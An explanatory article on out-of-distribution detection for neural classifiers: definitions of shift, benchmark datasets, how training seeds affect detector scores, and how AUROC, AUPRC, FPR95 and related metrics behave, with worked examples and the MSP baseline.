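# Out-of-distribution detection: baselines, tests on held-out shifts, and the stability of AUROC and AUPRC across random seeds

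## What out-of-distribution detection is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). An OOD detector is the part of the system that flags OOD inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers and is motivated by the fact that they return one of their known classes whatever the image shows. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that labels a selfie as a dish. It also gives a more serious example from driving, in which a car that meets a scene unlike anything in its training should warn the driver and hand over control.

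### From an image to a decision

Take a neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and follow one photograph of a cat through it. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, one per pixel and colour. Layer after layer transforms the grid, and the output of the last layer but one is the image's *features*, a list h of perhaps several hundred or a couple of thousand numbers that reflect patterns useful for telling the two classes apart. The final layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each class k:

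z_k = w_k · h + b_k

Training sets the weights w_k and the offset b_k. The sums z_k are the *logits*. Suppose they come to 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Cat gets about 0.95 and dog about 0.05, so the predicted class is cat. Softmax keeps only the difference between the logits, so logits of 14 and 11 would give the same probabilities as 4 and 1. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) treats this as a loss of useful information, since the size of the logits can help separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

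A detector reduces one of these intermediate results to a single number, the OOD score s(x) of the input x. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two large families of detectors. Feature-based detectors typically measure how far the features of the new image lie from those of the training images. Logit-based detectors use the logits or the softmax probabilities. The oldest and simplest of them uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class. A low MSP suggests that the input is OOD, so 1 − MSP can serve as the score, which is 0.05 for the cat above. Many detectors in both families are *post-hoc*, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it, which matters when training takes a lot of compute.

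The detector flags an input as OOD if its score s(x) is at or above a threshold λ, and otherwise accepts the classifier's answer. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane. If the logits are 2.2 for cat and 1.8 for dog, the MSP is 0.60, the score is 0.40, and the detector flags the image. But the logits could equally be 4 and 1, which give a score of about 0.05, and the aeroplane would then pass as a cat. Li and colleagues explain that the classifier may be confident about an aeroplane that happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs, however little it resembles either.

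Papers differ on the sign of the score. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, assigns high scores to OOD inputs, as above, while *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) assigns them to ID inputs. Flipping the sign converts one convention into the other. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass and the other 5% trigger false alarms. Because the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the application, they mostly compare detectors with metrics that cover all thresholds, such as AUROC.

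### Semantic and covariate shift

The aeroplane is an example of *semantic shift* because the picture shows something new, and neither of the network's two labels is correct for it. In *covariate shift*, the input changes but the correct label is still available. A blurred photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog", and a good network may well predict that.

Training examples are pairs of an input x and a label y drawn from a distribution P(x, y). *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, that leaves P(y|x), the relation between input and label, unchanged. Under semantic shift, the test labels and the training labels have no class in common. Moving from photographs to cartoons, or from one hospital's scanner to another's, is a covariate shift, while the appearance of a disease absent from the training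 records is a semantic shift. Real datasets often mix the two. Pictures of new classes usually also come from new cameras and new photographers, so a detector that flags them may be reacting to the new classes or to the change in how the pictures were taken.

### The usual datasets, near and far

Most of the tests use a handful of public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes. SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from street-level photographs. The version of ImageNet used in this field has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. iNaturalist is a large collection of plant and animal photographs, and OOD tests commonly use a subset of 10,000. Textures has 5,640 images of surface patterns.

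Researchers usually take one dataset as ID and others as OOD, after removing overlapping classes. *Near-OOD* data closely resemble the training data, while *far-OOD* data hardly resemble them at all. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near because it also contains small photographs of everyday objects, whereas SVHN and Textures are far. Definitions of the boundary vary. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used "near" for data with semantic shift alone and "far" for data that also had an obvious covariate shift. This is awkward when ImageNet is the ID set, because its thousand diverse classes leave little that is clearly far away in content. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, which put iNaturalist and Textures in the far group. This is practical, but "near" then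 means "hard for current detectors", so a low average score on the near group partly results from the sorting.

### Which differences should raise an alarm

Any two pictures differ in some way, so calling an input out-of-distribution requires deciding which differences count. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty by brightening CIFAR-10 test images step by step. Their network's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from 2 to 4. The images at factor 2 are visibly altered, yet the network still classifies four in five correctly. There is no natural cutoff at which the images become out-of-distribution, and Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution (ID). By convention, benchmarks also count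 the test split that belongs to the training set as ID.

Even a formal definition leaves a choice about what counts as OOD. Zhang and colleagues define one distribution as OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the other has practically none. Taken literally, this would make blurred dogs OOD for any network trained only on sharp photographs. Yet the same paper classes a blurry dog as in-distribution because its label is still a known one. This choice is based on what people want from an image classifier, not on probability densities. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses a broader definition that includes both new labels and feature values outside the training set.

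In their survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues define "distribution" according to the application. For most classification tasks, they take it to mean the distribution of labels, so a detector should flag only new classes. A medical classifier may need to be far more conservative and refuse any image that departs from its training data, including one from an unfamiliar scanner. Both policies are reasonable, but flagging a blurred photo of a dog, when dogs are a training class, is a success under the second and a false alarm under the first.

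The distinction between a new class and an altered input can depend on what the classifier has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles and then shown a cat. The cat is a new class according to the labels. But a network can tell dogs from vehicles just by learning to tell animals from vehicles, and if it has done that, a cat is only an unusual example of the "animal" side. We can't tell from the labels alone which description fits a given network.

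### Neighbouring problems

The task closest to OOD detection is detecting the classifier's own mistakes, also known as misclassification or failure detection. An alarm is correct if the classifier's answer is wrong, wherever the input came from. Guérin and colleagues point to two ways in which this differs from OOD detection. A brightened truck that the network still recognises is OOD by many definitions, and rejecting it discards a correct answer. An ordinary test photograph of a cat that the network takes for a dog is ID, so a perfect OOD detector would not flag the error. When the OOD inputs belong to a new class, the first mismatch cannot occur because every answer to them is wrong, but the second still can.

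They conclude that safety monitors should be graded on errors, which are unambiguous and easy to count on labelled data. This seems right for a system where only wrong outputs matter. OOD detection is still needed because some systems must detect when a new class has appeared, for instance to collect examples and learn it, as Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note. Retraining also affects the two tasks differently. A second network makes different mistakes, so the correct labels for failure detection change from one network to the next, whereas in OOD detection the ID and OOD inputs stay fixed and only the scores change.

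Open-set recognition is nearly the same problem as OOD detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes its standard form, in which a model is trained on K of the N classes in a dataset and tested on all N. The model must both classify the K known classes and detect the others, and OOD detection shares both requirements. The two differ mainly by convention, since open-set tests split a single dataset by class while OOD tests tend to add entire other datasets.

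Anomaly detection differs more because it treats all normal inputs as one group, without distinguishing between their classes. A typical task is to find scratched or broken parts on a production line after training on pictures of sound ones. Salehi and colleagues add that the training data may contain unnoticed anomalies. Li and colleagues observe that an anomaly may be a rare member of the distribution that produced the training data, so it need not indicate a change of distribution.

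Generalisation to shifted data aims instead to classify the shifted inputs correctly. Domain generalisation, for example, tries to build classifiers that train on sharp photographs and still give the right answer on cartoons or blurred photographs of the same classes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) therefore assigns covariate shift to domain generalisation and new classes to OOD detection. The two aims conflict when a detector rejects an input that the classifier could have classified correctly.

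### What a seed controls

Training a neural network uses numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting state. The *seed* is the integer that sets that state. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) lists what depends on these numbers: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, random alterations of the training images, dropout (switching off random units during training), and sometimes the split into training and test data. Changing the seed can change all of these, while the data, architecture and code stay the same.

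Experiments differ in what the seed changes. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls both the initial weights and the data order in one set of experiments, but only the initial weights in the rest. Two papers that each report "five seeds" may therefore have varied different things. A fixed seed also doesn't guarantee an identical run. Bertrand and colleagues found that implementations of the same random number generator in different software libraries can produce different numbers from the same starting state. Parallel hardware also adds rounding differences. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a small hardware effect when it retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed. The spread in the generator's quality score was 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied.

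Two training runs with different seeds often reach almost the same test accuracy but can still give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model computes a single logit, w · x, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights w. Each adjustment is a weighted sum of training inputs, so any part of w at right angles to all of them keeps its random initial value. A test image from the same source as the training data has almost no component in those directions, so the unchanged part of w hardly affects its logit. An unfamiliar input may have a large component there, in which case much of its logit depends on the seed. Deep networks are not linear, and some training methods shrink unused weights, but in general, training constrains a network's outputs mainly on data like the training data.

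In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Mean accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the images but only 0.3 on brightened ones, so the effect of the seed depends heavily on the shift. Networks with similar average accuracy can also give different answers for individual images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two of the networks gave different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with about 25% for ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes.

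Studies of the training process support this. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that different random initialisations lead to entirely different solutions, which differ in their predictions as well as their weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes these solutions as separated by barriers of high loss, meaning weight settings that classify the training data badly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), data order affected accuracy on OOD data about as much as initial weights did, and neither affected accuracy on ID data.

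An OOD score is a function of the network's features or logits, so these differences affect it too. Fang and colleagues trained five copies of one network on ImageNet, with accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. They also report that, across five seeds of a single architecture, the share of OOD images that the RankFeat detector accepted as ID ranged from 46.58% to 84.70%, with the threshold set each time to accept 95% of ID images. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, found similar instability over ten seeds. They suggest that the boundaries between classes are fairly stable from run to run but the underlying features are not. If so, a change of seed is most likely to affect detectors that measure distances between features.

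## What AUROC, AUPRC and FPR95 measure

Papers on OOD detection usually report two or three of AUROC, AUPRC (often written AUPR) and FPR95. The RankFeat figures above give the share of OOD images that pass when 95% of ID images pass, which is one form of FPR95. Researchers compute all three metrics from the scores a detector gives to a labelled mix of ID and OOD inputs.

Each metric needs a "positive" class, the one the detector is meant to find. Taking OOD as positive, three ratios describe a detector at a given threshold:

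- true positive rate (TPR), also called recall = flagged OOD inputs / all OOD inputs
- false positive rate (FPR) = flagged ID inputs / all ID inputs
- precision = flagged OOD inputs / all flagged inputs

### One ranking worked by hand

Suppose a test set has four ID inputs, with MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD inputs, with MSPs of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.55. The OOD score is 1 − MSP. The table lists the inputs from highest to lowest OOD score. Each row gives the three ratios when the threshold equals that row's score, so the detector flags that input and every input above it.

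| OOD score | Input | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | OOD | 1/3 | 0 | 1/1 |
| 0.40 | ID | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.30 | OOD | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.10 | ID | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.08 | OOD | 3/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 |
| 0.05 | ID | 3/3 | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.01 | ID | 3/3 | 4/4 | 3/7 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls. Here it climbs in steps from (0, 0) to (1, 1). AUROC is the area under the curve. The curve is at height 1/3 for a quarter of the width, 2/3 for another quarter and 1 for the remaining half, so AUROC is 0.75.

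The area also has a simpler meaning. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For OOD detection, with S for the score:

AUROC = P(S_OOD > S_ID) + ½ P(S_OOD = S_ID)

The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The OOD input at 0.45 outscores all four ID inputs, the one at 0.30 outscores three and the one at 0.08 outscores two, so AUROC is again 9/12 = 0.75. A random detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which introduced the MSP baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) offered a rough scale on which 0.9 and above is excellent and 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, though they called it debatable.

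The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and AUPRC is the area under that one. A common way to compute it is average precision:

AP = Σ_j (R_j − R_{j−1}) P_j

where R_j and P_j are recall and precision at the j-th distinct score, counting down from the highest. Recall rises only at the rows that hold an OOD input, by 1/3 each time, so AP is the mean of the precisions there: (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 ≈ 0.76.

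Joining the points with straight lines instead of using average precision gives 0.71 for the same seven inputs. The gap can be much larger when many inputs share a score. For example, in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) ran ten popular tools on one set of cell-type predictions and got six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first or last depending on the tool. AUPRC values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers state how they were computed.

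### The share of OOD inputs

If each ID input appears three times, there are twelve ID inputs and the same three OOD inputs. The detector is no better or worse, and AUROC stays at 0.75 because each OOD input still scores higher than the same fraction of ID inputs. But the precisions at the three OOD rows become 1, 2/5 and 3/9, and average precision drops from 0.76 to 0.58.

The cause is that TPR and FPR are each fractions of a single class, while precision mixes the two. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, the detector flags π · TPR of the inputs correctly and (1 − π) · FPR wrongly, so

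precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

A detector's precision can change with the share of inputs that are OOD even when its ROC curve stays the same. At a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, precision is 0.475/0.525, or about 90%, when half the inputs are OOD. When 1% are OOD, 10,000 inputs contain 100 OOD inputs, of which the detector flags 95, and 9,900 ID inputs, of which it flags 990. Only 95 of the 1,085 flagged inputs are OOD, so precision is about 9%.

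Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations to test how AUROC and AUPRC depend on the share of positives. They drew 10,000 scores at a time from fixed distributions for three classifiers of different skill, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50% of the total. Over 1,000 repeats, each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same as the share of positives changed, while its AUPRC changed drastically. They also tried to correct AUPRC by subtracting a random detector's value, by dividing by it, and by rescaling the range between random and perfect. None of these removed the dependence, because the effect of the share also depends on the shape of the classifier's curve.

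A random detector's AUPRC equals the share of positives, π, apart from small-sample effects. Such a detector flags OOD and ID inputs at equal rates, so its precision is π at every threshold. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, point to a common test in which one CIFAR-10 class is normal and the other nine are anomalies. Random scores give an AUPRC of 0.90 in that test.

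In OOD benchmarks, the share of OOD inputs usually depends on how many images each dataset has. The main ImageNet test of Zhang and colleagues pairs 45,000 ID images with each of two near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard (49,000 images) and NINCO (5,879). With OOD as the positive class, a random detector would get an AUPRC of about 0.52 on SSB-hard and 0.12 on NINCO, so a lower AUPRC on NINCO would not show that its images are harder to detect.

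### Which class is positive

Swapping the positive class and reversing the scores to match doesn't change AUROC, because the same pairs remain in the right order. AUPRC does change, so many papers report it twice, as AUPR-Out with OOD inputs as positive and as AUPR-In with ID inputs as positive. In the original example, AUPR-Out is 0.76 against a random value of 3/7, or 0.43, and AUPR-In is 0.85 against a random value of 4/7, or 0.57. Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the random value next to every result, but later papers often omit it. The omission matters because the random value can be high. In their tables, it is 67% for an AUPR-Out of 97%.

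*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, takes the harmonic mean of AUPR-In and AUPR-Out and describes it as a balanced metric. This mean still depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs. Tripling the ID inputs in the example raises AUPR-In to 0.94 and lowers AUPR-Out to 0.58, which reduces the harmonic mean from 0.80 to 0.72.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats ID as positive. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, treats OOD as positive. Its threshold detects 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly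 flagged as OOD.

In the seven-input example, accepting at least 95% of ID inputs means accepting all four, which lets through two of the three OOD inputs, or 67%. Catching at least 95% of OOD inputs means catching all three, which also flags two of the four ID inputs, or 50%. The gap can be much wider. If ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, AUROC is 0.81, but FPR95 is 43% with ID as positive and 90% with OOD as positive. Neither FPR95 value can be computed from the other without the full ROC curve.

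*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out this mismatch. It counts Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) and the first version of OpenOOD among the works that treat ID as positive, but Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as their precedent for treating OOD as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper can support either convention because it reports precision-recall areas both ways.

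Despite the warning, papers still differ on which class is positive. In 2026, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* defines FPR95 with ID as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning, uses OOD. Some papers mix the two conventions. *GOLD* (2025) first defines FPR95 as the error rate on OOD examples when 95% of ID examples pass, then a few lines later describes it as the probability of mistaking ID samples for OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* names OOD as the positive class but sets the threshold where 95% of ID data are correct. Under that definition the false positive rate would always be 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of OOD images missed. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) avoids this confusion by giving its own formula and stating what studies that use the other convention report.

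### Is AUPRC better when OOD inputs are rare?

Papers on OOD detection often recommend AUPRC over AUROC when OOD inputs are rare, arguing that AUROC is then too optimistic. *GOLD* and *What Information Matters?* (2026), both on OOD detection in graphs, give this advice. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a version of it in 2016, writing that AUPR adjusts for different base rates.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the advice is wrong as a general rule. Their starting point is a pair of formulas. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen OOD input, FPR(t) the share of ID inputs scoring above t, and P(S > t) the share of all inputs scoring above t. Then

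AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(S > t)]

where E is the average over OOD inputs. The second line follows from the definition of precision, since the wrong flags make up a fraction (1 − π) · FPR(t) / P(S > t) of all flags. For a fixed test set, the only difference between the metrics that depends on the detector is the division by P(S > t). At high scores the detector flags few inputs and the divisor is small, so a false alarm there costs more.

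Among the seven inputs, an ID input sits directly above an OOD input in two places, at ranks 2 and 3 and at ranks 4 and 5. Swapping the inputs in either place puts one more of the twelve ID-OOD pairs in order and raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83. Average precision rises from 0.76 to 0.87 if the swap is at ranks 2 and 3, but only to 0.81 if it is at ranks 4 and 5. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any one such mistake adds the same amount to AUROC, but adds more to AUPRC the higher up the ranking it occurs.

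On this account, the choice depends on which mistakes matter. If a hospital can review only the twenty most suspicious scans a day, errors near the top of the list use up limited review time, so AUPRC is a good fit. If missing an unfamiliar case is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital will set a low threshold, and the errors that matter will be further down the list, where AUPRC gives them little weight. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC in that case, and also for comparing models when nobody yet knows how they will be used.

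AUPRC also raises a concern about fairness. When positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction to the ranking that raises AUPRC most tends to be in the group where positives are common. In simulations with positive rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and under one procedure it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar rates and clearer where the rates differed more. The theorem behind this concern assumes perfectly calibrated scores in the low-rate group. Few OOD scores would satisfy that, so for OOD detection this is more a reason for caution than a proven harm.

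McDermott and colleagues also searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. Richardson and colleagues trace the idea to a passing remark in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich that ROC curves can look overly optimistic when the classes are very unequal in size.

The advice is still partly right. With 1% OOD inputs and a TPR of 95%, at least half the alarms are correct only if the FPR is about 1% or lower. A user who needs that precision has no use for the higher false positive rates, which make up 99% of the width of the ROC curve. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUROC can mislead readers about this, but argue that it doesn't make AUROC worse for ranking models. However, AUROC can also rank two detectors poorly if their ROC curves cross. Richardson and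 colleagues simulated such a pair, which had nearly equal AUROC although one was clearly better at low false positive rates. The two detectors differed in AUPRC and in the area under the ROC curve up to an FPR of 10%. Unlike AUPRC, this partial area does not vary with the share of positives.

That partial area seems better where false alarms must be rare. A benchmark's AUPRC describes precision at the benchmark's mix of inputs, so if half of those are OOD, it is a poor guide to precision in a deployment where one in a hundred is. The precision formula can give an estimate for the deployment from TPR, FPR and a guess at π.

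### The threshold

AUROC and AUPRC use only the order of the scores. Suppose one detector gives every ID input a score below 0.1 and every OOD input a score above 0.9, while another puts all ID scores just under 0.50 and all OOD scores just over it. Both have an AUROC of 1, but any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 works for the first detector, while a small error in setting the threshold for the second could flag every input or none. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that the standard metrics do not reflect this difference. They also object to how benchmarks apply FPR95. When the threshold depends on the OOD data, a benchmark can use a different one for each test set, whereas a deployed system needs a single threshold chosen before the OOD inputs arrive.

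The table gives results, in percentages, for two detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID: ODIN, which scores images by a modified MSP, and SNGP, a network trained to preserve distances between inputs. The threshold was set in two ways, either so that 5% of ID images raise a false alarm or so that the false alarm and miss rates are equal on a validation set, CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet contains reduced-size ImageNet photographs, and LSUN contains scenes.

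| OOD test set | Detector | AUROC | OOD missed, 5% false alarms | OOD missed, threshold from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ODIN | 99.1 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet | SNGP | 97.4 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| LSUN | ODIN | 97.9 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| LSUN | SNGP | 99.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.9 | 50.9 | 17.0 |
| SVHN | SNGP | 99.1 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

The lower miss rates in the last column come with higher false alarm rates, 19.6% for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP. ODIN's AUROC of 90% on SVHN is "excellent" or close to it on the rough scale, but ODIN misses half the house numbers at a 5% false alarm rate.

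Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose an additional metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). With scores between 0 and 1, they plot FPR and the miss rate (the false negative rate, FNR) against the threshold and average the two areas:

AUTC = (area under FPR + area under FNR) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1 gets an AUTC of 0, and a random detector gets 0.5. The area under the FPR curve is the mean ID score, and the area under the FNR curve is one minus the mean OOD score, so AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score) / 2. For the seven inputs, the mean ID score is 0.14 and the mean OOD score is 0.28, so the AUTC is 0.43.

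AUTC measures the distance between two averages, so it depends on the scale of the scores, as its inventors acknowledge. In the cat-and-dog classifier, 1 − MSP can't exceed 0.5, so AUTC can't fall below 0.25 however well the detector separates the two groups. Doubling every score would lower that floor to 0, and if the threshold also doubled, no decision would change. A better AUTC also doesn't guarantee fewer misses. On TinyImageNet, SNGP has the better value, 26% against 34%, but misses three times as many OOD images at the 5% false alarm rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves leave open whether wider separation leads to more robust detection. At least one applied paper, *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, describes AUTC among its evaluation metrics.

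Their practical recommendation, which is easier to accept than the metric, is to fix one threshold from ID data or a separate validation set, keep it for every OOD test set, and report both error rates. *OOD-RL-Bench* also advises against choosing a detector for deployment by AUROC alone, because the choice depends on whether ranking, false alarms or speed of detection matters most.

### The error from a finite test set

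Any AUROC is an estimate from a limited number of inputs, and another sample from the same two distributions would give a slightly different one. Hanley and McNeil derived an approximate standard error. Writing A for AUROC, and n_O and n_I for the numbers of OOD and ID inputs,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_O − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_I − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_O · n_I)

Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one random ID input, and Q₂ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random ID inputs. For a fixed A, both depend only slightly on the shape of the score distributions, and Hanley and McNeil suggest Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

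In their example, A is 0.85 with 40 cases of each kind. Then Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781, and the standard error is 0.044, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.94. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. For the seven inputs above, A is 0.75 with a standard error of 0.20, so the estimate gives almost no information about the true value of A.

A second method, from DeLong and colleagues, makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) describes it. The method computes the fraction of ID inputs that each OOD input outscores, and the fraction of OOD inputs that outscore each ID input. The variance of AUROC is approximately the sample variance of the first set of fractions divided by n_O, plus that of the second set divided by n_I. For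 the seven inputs this gives a standard error of 0.22, close to the other formula's result.

Image benchmarks are large enough to make this error small. With 9,000 ID images, as in the CIFAR-10 test of OpenOOD v1.5, and as many OOD images, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.0024. But the smaller class limits precision. With 10,000 ID inputs and only 100 OOD inputs, the standard error is 0.021, and adding ID inputs barely reduces it. Hermary and colleagues scored inputs at random 100 times for each class ratio. AUROC averaged 0.5 at every ratio, but in the extreme case its average upward deviation reached about 0.25, as it would in a test with a single positive input.

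These formulas assume that the inputs are independent draws, but a hundred frames from one video carry far less information than a hundred independent images. They also treat the trained network as fixed, so they leave out variation between training runs. Two detectors scored on the same images need a paired comparison because their errors are correlated.

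## The maximum-softmax-probability baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the MSP detector in 2016. Salehi and colleagues credit them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and making the task easy to test. Earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or private datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead trained on one existing public dataset and took OOD inputs from another. They also showed that a detector can work from a classifier's label probabilities, p(y|x), without a model of the inputs, p(x).

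The paper uses MSP in the same way to detect the classifier's own errors and to detect OOD inputs. The detector needs no OOD examples and has no settings to tune.

### Results in vision, text and speech

The image classifiers were a small fully connected network for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and a larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In error detection, MSP reached an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. With errors as the positive class, AUPRC was 48%, 43% and 62%, compared with 1.7%, 5% and 21% for a random detector. CIFAR-100 has the highest AUPRC despite the lowest AUROC because its classifier gets one image in five wrong, a much higher error rate than on the other two datasets.

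Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a wider range of models for OOD detection. Simple classifiers sorted film reviews, newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories. A recurrent network trained on the Wall Street Journal labelled each word's part of speech, and another recognised speech sounds in TIMIT, a set of English recordings. The table gives some of their results as percentages, with OOD as the positive class for AUPRC.

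| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | AUPR-Out | Random AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 95 | 97 | 67 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91 | 96 | 73 |
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96 | 96 | 48 |
| MNIST | notMNIST (printed characters) | 85 | 88 | 50 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 | 50 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 60 | 11 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 75 | 45 | 16 |
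| Reuters, 40 subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 95 | 60 | 7.2 |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80 | 41 | 7.7 |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61 | 30 | 14 |
| English speech | The same with street noise | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85 | 90 | 66 |

The baseline has the same AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SUN as on Reuters against its held-out subjects, but very different AUPR-Out values, because two thirds of the inputs are OOD in the first test and only about one in fourteen in the second.

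The newswire tagger gives the clearest evidence that close shifts are harder to detect. The same network separated newspaper words from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but from weblogs with only 61%. Weblogs are closer to newspapers in style, and Hendrycks and Gimpel marked them as atypically close to the training data. The results of 95% and above on other tests therefore give far too optimistic a picture of detection on such text. However, how similar the data look to people does not fully explain the differences between results. Gaussian noise looks nothing like a digit, yet MSP detected it less well than Omniglot's handwritten characters. The two tests with held-out topics also gave very different results, 75% and 95%, though they used different texts and classifiers.

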